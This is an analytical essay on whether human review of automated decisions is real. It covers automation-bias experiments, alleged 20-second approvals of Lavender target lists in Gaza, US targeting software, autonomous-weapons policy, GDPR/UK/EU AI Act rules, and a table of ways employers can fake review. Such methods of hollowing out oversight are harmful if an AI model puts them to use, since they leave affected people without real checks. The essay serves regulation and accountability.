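Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied a similar task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some were then offered advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answers. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew a lot.

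If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them trust software too much. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey. They had no military training, and no lives depended on their answers.

In another 2024 experiment, Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, had people decide whether to fire on targets in a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, made a choice and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's advice was random, but when it disagreed, participants reversed their choice in most cases, which made their decisions substantially worse. The images were deliberately hard to remember, which probably made people more willing to defer, but an officer who glances at a grainy video has a similar problem.

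Neither experiment tested trained crews over weeks of work, when fatigue and a long run of correct alarms would matter most. American lawmakers have also started to worry about lost skill. A draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects soldiers' essential skills, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

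### Lavender

The best-known allegations about software that proposes targets concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation *‘Lavender’* (+972 Magazine, 2024) described a system that marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The article reported that the system marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. It draws on six Israeli intelligence officers, whom it identifies only by initials.

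Those officers said the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists without requiring anyone to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had marked a person. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, slightly less time than TikTok's moderators in Berlin had for each video. He said he used the time mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

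The Israeli military disputes this, saying that the software's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). It also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that it reviewed targets carefully before each strike, according to Sumability's summary of CNN's coverage, *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*.

The two accounts overlap, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target and then approves it has formally made the decision. They disagree over whether the software picked out individuals and how closely anyone checked them. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot settle the matter without the army's records of individual decisions.

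If the officers' account is right, the check could catch hardly any of the mistakes that mattered. Confirming that the target is a man catches cases where the software has marked a woman. But if it has marked a male aid worker or a man with the wrong phone, he will always pass the check, however carefully the officer looks.

According to +972, the army approved wider use of the system after officers checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 percent had the suspected link to Hamas. This audit by people over the loop estimated the system's error rate. If the same rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them had no such link. The audit did not make the later checks better at finding them.

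The short checks were a choice about staffing and the pace of attacks. The speed of the threat did not require them, as it does when a missile is approaching. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 people takes about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, which 55 officers working eight hours a day could finish in six weeks. Half an hour might still be too little to establish who someone is, and the longer checks would have slowed the army's attacks.

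Software creates this pressure by making it faster to identify targets. The Cipher Brief's *Futuristic Targeting Is Already Here* cites reporting that the Israeli military went from identifying 10 targets in ten days to 100. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets a tenth of the attention.

### Target lists in Iran and Ukraine

The United States has confirmed more about its own use of such software. Its main system, Maven Smart System, grew out of a 2017 project to have software search drone video for objects. It now combines about 179 streams of data on one digital map, according to the journalist Katrina Manson in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). An officer can click on a dot on the map and use its coordinates for an attack.

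American forces used AI tools extensively in the 2026 war with Iran. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said under oath that the military had used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That is an average of about one target every three minutes. This average doesn't show how long people reviewed each target, because several teams can work at once and planners may have approved some targets long before.

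Manson reports that language models, including Anthropic's Claude, speed up the work that follows the detection of targets in images but do not find the targets themselves. According to her figures, cited in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. If a person spent half an hour on each of 5,000 targets a day, the work would fill more than 300 eight-hour shifts, though processing a target is not the same as approving it.

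*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an earlier demonstration in which a team of 20 using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Most of those 2,000 presumably did not approve anything. But analysts who gather and compare evidence also notice when something looks wrong, so cutting their number can remove checks that nobody had listed as human oversight.

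Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said that people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) supports him, arguing that human judgment remains central to targeting. The public figures do not contradict this, but they also do not show how long officers spent on each target, how many proposals they rejected, or how often the software was wrong, all of which are needed to calculate a catch rate.

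A final human decision may not be enough to prevent a mistaken strike. Early in the war, the United States mistakenly hit an Iranian girls' school. American data labelled the school as a military facility, reportedly because the information was out of date, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This does not establish that AI caused the mistake, since an officer working without AI could have made it too. An officer who checks a proposed target against the same outdated database will confirm the error. To catch it, the officer needs more recent information, such as footage of children arriving at the school, and enough time to review it.

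In Ukraine, the time between finding and attacking a target became very short. Manson describes an American cell, set up early in the Russian invasion, that shared what it called "points of information" with Ukrainian forces, sometimes only seconds before the Ukrainians attacked. The cell avoided the legal term "target". The Americans knew how the software had found a vehicle, while the Ukrainians decided whether to fire. This separated the decision from evidence that could help prevent a wrong strike.

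The Pentagon may be preparing to move people from in the loop to on the loop. It revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the new text. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, relays a Bloomberg report that the new text envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". One quoted phrase does not show that such a system is in use, and "actions" could mean something short of an attack.

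### What the American directive requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version. Its central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target:

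- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and suggest them, and steer itself to the one the operator picks.
- An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated it.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage.

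These correspond roughly to having a person in the loop, out of the loop and on the loop. An operator can select a group of targets, but it has to be a particular group, such as "that formation of tanks" rather than "any tank of this model".

The directive bans none of these weapons. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons are exempt from this extra review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need.

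The directive does not require a human in the loop or use that phrase, although many people, some of them at the Pentagon, believe it requires one. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft experiment and worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the omission was intentional. His example is a future missile for use where the enemy is jamming communications. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and it looks for an enemy aircraft and destroys it. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz holds that the commander's and operator's decisions supply the human judgment.

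His other example is Phalanx, a gun that has protected American ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it but can switch it to automatic mode when there are too many incoming missiles to handle. People exercise judgment when they authorise the gun's use and when they switch it to automatic mode.

A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Horowitz thinks such statements confuse authorising a military operation, which a person always does, with approving each target, which no rule requires a person to do. He would drop the loop vocabulary for autonomous weapons. The exception is nuclear weapons, where a 2022 policy document promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions about their use.

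*Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, reads the directive more strictly. It takes the standard to mean in practice that people must be able to understand, intervene in and override the system. The text partly supports this, since it requires clear procedures for switching functions off. But Horowitz's reading fits the wording better, because the definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems with and without a supervisor, so an override cannot be a condition for every weapon.

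The directive also appears to leave out software that only compiles a target list, because it does not apply to systems that are not weapons. Suppose an officer approves a name from such a list in 20 seconds and a crew drops a guided bomb. An operator has selected the target, so the bomb is at most a semi-autonomous weapon and needs no senior review. The bomb's design must still allow "appropriate" judgment, but the directive sets no minimum time for the officer's check. A bill from the House Armed Services Committee would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called this a "big change".

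In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct it as needed, but does not mention keeping a person in the loop.

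### Three standards, word by word

Each part of the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" is open to interpretation. "Appropriate" sets no minimum. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an official explanation that it is "a flexible term" because no single level of judgment suits every case. "Levels" allows a senior commander to supply the judgment instead of the operator. A person can exercise "judgment" hours before the weapon finds a target. "Over the use of force" is broader than "over each attack". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording when it revised the directive.

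"Meaningful human control" became a slogan after the British organisation Article 36 proposed it in 2013. "Control" is more demanding than "judgment" because it suggests that the person can still affect what happens. "Meaningful" is meant to exclude an operator who presses a button without understanding the situation. Supporters have never agreed on how much information or time an operator needs, or on whether the phrase applies to each attack or to the weapon's use as a whole.

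American governments have consistently rejected the phrase "meaningful human control". Horowitz argues that it implies more supervision than people have over many existing guided missiles, let alone unguided shells. This is a fair objection to the strictest reading of the phrase, though a gunner who fires a shell at a chosen spot knows roughly where it will land. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, disagrees with the official position and argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control.

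The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, made more specific proposals in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and those that target people. For the rest, it proposes limits:

- on targets, allowing only things that are military by nature, such as a tank or a warship
- on duration, area and scale, so that a person can judge the circumstances of a specific attack
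- on situations, keeping the weapons away from places where civilians are present
- on the interface, so that people can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

The ICRC connects these limits to the broader slogan "meaningful human control". Its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued on 18 November while states were meeting in Geneva, urges them to preserve such control.

Limits on area and duration reduce the number of things a weapon can mistake for a target. Suppose a drone has a one in 1,000 chance of mistaking any civilian vehicle for an enemy rocket launcher. If it passes 50 civilian vehicles, the chance that it mistakes at least one for a launcher is about 5 percent. If it searches a larger area for longer and passes 1,000, the chance rises to 63 percent, even though the software is equally accurate. A limit on scale, such as one warhead per drone, then caps the damage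 from a mistake.

The American directive contains a similar rule but lets the military set the limits on time and area. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", or else stop or request more input. A commander who intends a drone to search a whole province for a day can comply with that rule.

The table compares how the standards would probably treat four cases.

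| Case | US directive | Meaningful human control | ICRC proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots at missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it | Allowed, with no extra senior review | Usually acceptable | Allowed within the limits |
| A missile that nobody can recall searches empty sea for a warship | Allowed after senior review | Depends on whether control before launch is enough | Doubtful, because nobody can switch it off |
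| A drone searches a town for armed men and attacks them | Not banned, but needs senior review and must be able to comply with the law | Most supporters would reject it | Banned |
| An officer approves a name from a software list in 20 seconds | No extra review, because an operator selected the target | Fails if the officer cannot really assess the target | Outside the limits on autonomous weapons, because a person selected the target |

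The last case most resembles the allegations about Gaza, and rules that focus on whether a weapon selects its own target barely apply to it. A requirement for meaningful human control does apply, because it concerns the quality of the person's involvement. But someone would first have to define "meaningful" with a test that an army could fail, such as a minimum review time, access to the raw intelligence, or a measured rate at which operators catch planted errors.

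The Senate committee's bill goes some way towards this. According to Liang, it would write the "appropriate levels" standard into law and require that operators can supervise and stop a weapon. It would also require the system to keep records of the data and logic behind its targets. Such records would let an investigator find out what the operator could have seen.

### Dignity, law and jammed signals

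Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to one that worked perfectly, because no human would have considered whether the particular person it killed should die. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called such weapons "morally repugnant".

The usual reply to the dignity argument is that artillery also kills people whom nobody has considered individually, and that knowing a person fired the shell would hardly comfort them. The same could be said of someone whose name an officer approved in 20 seconds. Defenders of the argument can accept this and criticise those practices too. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, which also kill whoever sets them off, although they did so more because mines harm civilians than because of concerns about dignity.

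The dignity argument also applies only to weapons that target people. The ICRC similarly proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and only restricting others.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armies may let probabilities replace the qualitative judgments that the law demands. Software might estimate that a building has an 85 percent chance of being a command post and that ten civilians are inside. Neither number determines whether destroying the post is worth ten lives. An army could decide in advance how many civilian deaths to accept for each type of target, and +972's sources allege that Israel did, allowing officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. A fixed limit cannot reflect how much a particular militant matters that day, so it removes the comparison that the law requires.

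Advocates of autonomy answer that a commander can sometimes make the judgment beforehand. Manson reports that American planners, discussing a war with China, argue that once civilian ships have had time to leave a section of sea, the military could treat everything in it as hostile. Software would then only need to detect a ship, not identify it. The argument is strongest for open water and the first hours of a battle. It is weaker if a fishing boat has a broken radio, or if a damaged warship surrenders while the weapon is still searching. The planners also worry that the weapons would attack American ships in the area, which suggests that they don't expect the software to tell ships apart reliably.

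Advocates of automation expect better precision as well as speed, which matters most in missile defence. People can make terrible mistakes even with good equipment. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's system recorded that it was climbing. An automatic system with the right rules might have held fire. But the automatic system was wrong when the Patriot shot down the Tornado, so the two cases don't establish whether people or automatic systems are more accurate in general.

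There is little public evidence that weapons which choose their own targets are precise. Manson found that American efforts to put automatic target recognition on drones had not succeeded. Software trained on large amounts of data from the Pacific could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, one of the easier things to recognise in war. The Cipher Brief describes the results of Ukrainian and Russian AI drones as mixed.

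Jamming is probably the most practical argument for autonomy, because an enemy who can block radio signals can disable any drone that needs an operator's approval. Horowitz expects the American military to fight without reliable communications in the Pacific. But designers can make a drone that loses its signal turn back, or continue to a target that the operator picked before the signal failed, so jamming doesn't force the drone to choose a target itself. If it continues, a person has still chosen the target, though they can no longer cancel the attack. An army that wants to give up that human decision and let the drone search for a new target therefore has to explain why turning back or attacking only chosen targets would not be enough.

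Retired general Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI in such decisions. If he is right, an army that waits for human approval may lose some fast engagements. That is a reason to automate defence against AI-controlled weapons, and perhaps attacks on ships and aircraft. It is a much weaker reason to let a machine hunt for individual people, because the enemy's faster software does not make fighters easier to tell apart from civilians.

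Horowitz largely accepts that distinction as a matter of technology. He finds it easier to imagine proving that an autonomous weapon works against ships or planes than against individuals, and hardest when the weapon must judge whether someone is a combatant. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. American policy leaves the decision to three senior officials, who could approve such a weapon if they found its tests convincing and lawyers agreed.

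## When the law counts a human review as real

Some laws apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone, so an organisation can try to avoid them by having a person approve whatever the machine proposes. Suppose a bank's software refuses 2,000 loan applications a day and a clerk clicks "confirm" on each one, which gives her about 14 seconds per applicant. Whether the law applies depends on whether her click makes the refusal a human decision. If it does, the applicants lose the protection the law gives people refused by a machine, even though nobody has considered their cases. A court that finds this unacceptable has to say what else the clerk should have done, and then has to ask what purpose human review should serve.

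### Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

The best-known law of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has at least the right to ask for a human to intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision.

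The bank can therefore rely on an exception and provide a human reviewer to applicants who ask for one. Or it can send every refusal to the clerk first and argue that Article 22 does not apply. If that argument succeeds, the bank does not have to provide these safeguards or the explanation of the software's logic that the GDPR requires for automated decisions.

In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely consumers are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of the method, but kept the factors and their weights as trade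 secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court reasoned that applicants would otherwise be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to give one if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, and the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

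SCHUFA partly settles where the loop begins and ends, since it holds that a scoring company cannot escape Article 22 just because someone else takes the last step. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that it was not obvious that a score is a "decision". The court did not examine whether anyone at the bank had reviewed the application properly, so the ruling gives little guidance on how much reviewing the clerk must do.

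How often a reviewer agrees with the software is also a poor measure of review. If software is wrong 1 percent of the time, a reviewer who catches half of its mistakes and wrongly changes one in 200 of its correct decisions will still agree with it about 99 percent of the time. A court that looked only at this figure could hardly tell her from a reviewer who approves every decision without reading the file.

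In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, discussed a compromise draft in February 2026. That draft appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Governments were still negotiating over the GDPR in May, when the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) set out a revised text. No amendment to Article 22 appears to have become law since.

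Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complains that the Council's caution was leaving more of the interpretation to regulators who already read the GDPR too strictly.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

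The act also relaxes the rules for decisions that fail the test. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine alone, provided they inform the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and give them access to a human. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British bank therefore has less reason than an EU bank to employ a token clerk, because its refusals are no longer presumed illegal if it admits they are automatic. The clinic that screens eye photographs still has a strong reason to pretend that a human makes its decisions, because it uses health data.

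The act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are exempt from the rules on automation if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The clinic's ten-minute window, in which a doctor could stop a result but might never look at it, would pass this test. The ordinary test requires a person to be meaningfully involved, so an unused opportunity is unlikely to be enough.

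Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its interpretation as a draft for consultation in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making), the reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
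- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to do this for every decision, before it takes effect, and the organisation should record how she was involved. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as often late, and a manager reviews the attendance data before deciding whether to warn the employee.

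Designing the system, typing in the data and doing occasional spot checks do not count as real human review. Spot checks fall short because the decisions outside the sample get no review. People over the loop therefore cannot satisfy the legal test, however good their work. Someone on the loop would probably fail too, unless she really assessed each case as it came through.

Organisations do not yet apply the idea of meaningful involvement consistently, according to the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026). The act lets a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that set out whether particular arrangements count.

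### What the EU AI Act will require

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person took part in a decision, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Content moderation is not on the list of high-risk uses, though the Digital Services Act has its own rule about staff supervising complaints.

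The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate:

- to understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
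- to stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- to interpret its output correctly
- to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it safely to a halt.

The article lists these abilities but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The duty to keep people aware of automation bias looks especially easy to meet with an on-screen warning. In the Pakistani trial, faulty AI advice lowered doctors' scores even though they had taken a course on using AI. Clear ways to override or stop a system matter more, because even an alert overseer can do nothing without them.

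The strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who sees the first one's answer may copy it.

EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The waiver may make sense when officers have to act at once, but it may also remove the check where a false match could get someone arrested or turned back at a border.

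None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a separate part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them. That part entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices.

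Some systems will be exempt for longer, because a provider that puts one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A private employer could therefore buy hiring software in 2029 that wasn't designed for effective oversight. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product safety laws protect people well enough to replace some of the AI Act's requirements, possibly including Article 14.

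The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. One reason given in the preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, is that international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. So an officer who receives a list of suspected command posts has no right under Article 14 to a system she can understand or override. The American Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop either. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security, so the boundary of the exemption is not always clear. For example, an intelligence service and the police might both use the same face-matching software.

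### What the reviewer's answer can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, by Chiodo and colleagues, offers a way to check whether a person has any real influence. It uses the "oracle machine" from the theory of computation, which follows a fixed procedure but can pause to query an outside source (the oracle) and then continue with the answer. Here the human is the oracle. A query is real only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and stopping the machine does not count as an output. This gives three set-ups.

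| | Trivial monitoring | Endpoint action | Involved interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions to the person | None | One, at the end | Several, with no limit fixed beforehand |
| Planning a car journey | The driver accepts or ignores one proposed route | The driver picks one of several routes | The software asks about the trip and may suggest taking the train |
| Deciding on a loan | The clerk can only halt a refusal | A loan officer sees the score and decides | The officer questions which data to use before there is a final score |
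| What the person can achieve | Block a bad result | Choose a better one, if the screen shows enough | Correct a bad assumption before it shapes the result |
| Likely failures | Boredom, automation bias, fear of stopping the process | Missing information, too little time, no later check | Tiredness, confused roles, many small inputs that change nothing |

Chiodo and colleagues make a formal argument for consulting people throughout the process. They model a machine under trivial monitoring as computing a total function, meaning that it produces an answer for every input without the person's help. Endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the machine turns the whole problem into one question and outputs the person's answer. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the machine can ask several questions, each of which can depend on earlier answers. With the same oracle (here,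 the person), a Turing reduction can solve more problems than a many-one reduction.

The theory treats answering a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions as nearly equivalent to making a single choice among all 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of answers. A person, unlike an oracle, can manage only the series of questions.

The 2019 Notre-Dame fire also shows that giving a person the formal power to decide may achieve little. The cathedral's alarm system was an endpoint action, because French alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, so a person had to confirm the fire first. The alarm message did not give the exact location. An unsupervised employee on his third day sent a guard to look, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

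Chiodo and colleagues argue that British and EU law handles these set-ups poorly in several ways. Words such as "meaningful" and "effective" rule out trivial monitoring without specifying what companies should build instead. The law also focuses on the end of the process, so substantial human work at earlier stages may not count. Lawmakers expect reviewers to protect fundamental rights even though reviewers may see only a probability score. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least endpoint action in high-stakes cases, and ideally involved interaction.

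The ICO's draft has since addressed part of the first complaint by listing what a reviewer should do. It confirms the second, since it gives no credit for design. That rule makes sense, because an engineer who chose sensible factors two years ago knew nothing about the applicant. But a regulator could still give credit to a loan officer who questions the data while the software is processing the case, because she is dealing with that particular applicant.

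The classification also undervalues the power to stop. It counts an officer who can only approve or reject a proposed strike as a trivial monitor, yet her rejection may save everyone in the building. Stopping is valuable when doing nothing is the safe result. It helps a loan applicant much less, because the applicant still has no loan after the clerk halts the refusal.

Chiodo and colleagues' reading of SCHUFA is questionable too. They describe a human reviewer at the lender who considered only the score, but the judgment contains no finding about such a reviewer.

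Their case for involved interaction is theoretical, with no experiment showing that it helps people catch more mistakes. They accept that it will not be the best approach everywhere. It also makes decisions harder to explain later. The more the person and the software respond to each other, the harder it is to trace the result to either of them, even with a complete log.

### Tests of a real review, and how to game them

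To judge whether a bank clerk is really reviewing applications, a regulator could look at her authority, information, time, competence and record of overrides, though an employer can fake each kind of evidence. The American exemption for software that advises doctors relies mainly on information, because the doctor must be able to check the basis for the advice.

| Test | What an employer can show | How to game it | A better check |
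|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A written power to override | Demand extra work or lower someone's rating after an override | Compare the treatment of reviewers who override often and rarely |
| Information | Access to the full file | Bury the relevant facts, or have the same software summarise them | See what reviewers open, and whether any of it is independent of the software |
| Time | Average minutes per case | Leave files open on the screen | See whether hard cases take longer than easy ones |
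| Competence | A training certificate | Run a short course that everyone passes | Test reviewers on old cases with known answers |
| Overrides | The share of decisions that reviewers changed | Set a quota, or make trivial changes | Check whether a sample of overrides and approvals was right |

A reviewer's formal authority to override a system can be worthless if using it is risky. In 2019 the ICO said that reviewers must be confident they won't be penalised for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). A form that looks harmless can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing, since people in the greenhouse gas experiment accepted more wrong figures when disagreeing took extra work.

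A minimum time is easier to enforce, and it would have exposed the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each refusal. But no single minimum suits every decision. Dooling, in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, describes a plan by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, to abolish half of all US federal regulations with the help of AI. Lawyers would have spent 30 minutes on each proposed and final rule. That is more than enough time to review a photograph, but Dooling argues that it is absurdly short for the legal complexities of a regulation.

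Dooling argues that officials who have a legal duty to give reasons must write those reasons themselves. Writing can reveal that an argument does not work, while someone editing a finished draft may accept its framing. A regulator could similarly ask the clerk for a short explanation in her own words. But a language model can now produce one in seconds, so the explanation is evidence of thought only if the regulator knows the clerk wrote it.

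Training is likely to remain weak evidence that a human review is real in the EU, because the 2026 amendments to the AI Act require organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Overrides are easy to count, which makes them attractive as evidence that human review is real. In 2019, the ICO advised flagging reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is essential because an attentive reviewer of accurate software will also agree nearly all the time. An employer concerned only with the count may set reviewers a quota, such as overriding 5 percent of decisions.

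Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and the quota requires 500 overrides. Even a reviewer who finds all 100 mistakes must also reverse 400 correct decisions to meet the quota, which raises the error rate from 1 to 4 percent. A reviewer who picks cases at random will on average fix five mistakes and add 495, for an error rate of 5.9 percent. Her record would look more independent than that of a careful colleague who overrode 100.

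A reviewer can pass all five tests and still not want to do the job. Chiodo and colleagues cite work by Sterz and others in which one condition for effective oversight is that the overseer's intentions fit its purpose. A well-trained doctor with plenty of time may refuse valid claims because she works for the insurer that would have to pay them.

Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible ways to test compliance with the AI Act, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. Most of the evidence an employer would offer in the five tests is closer to a checklist. Planting known mistakes is closer to an experiment, because it measures what the reviewer catches.

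Employers can also game planted mistakes by making them obvious or telling reviewers when to expect them. An outside body could prevent some of this by choosing the cases from real errors found through appeals or audits. Small organisations would still struggle to get a clear answer. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted mistakes, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 27 to 73 percent.

Besides catching mistakes, a reviewer may have to respond to the people a decision affects. A refused applicant who says the bank has confused her with someone else needs an officer who will deal with that objection, and a photographer who complains about a moderation decision needs a moderator who will do the same. An inspector could sample such complaints and check whether each reply answers what the person wrote, and whether the reviewer ever changed a decision because of a complaint.

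## Who answers when the decision is wrong

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars, a Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's built-in automatic braking was off because Uber's software was driving. Uber employed a safety driver to take over in an emergency, but video showed her looking down just before the crash. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

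*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who are blamed when an automated system fails to the part of a car that is built to crumple in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology, because the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

Another of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down, and the aircraft stalled. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading, and it sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing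 the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots.

Elish objects that the pilots took most of the blame, even though designers, managers and regulators had all shaped what happened in the cockpit. Elish does not argue that the pilots flew well. American aviation rules encourage blaming pilots by making the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. The autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly.

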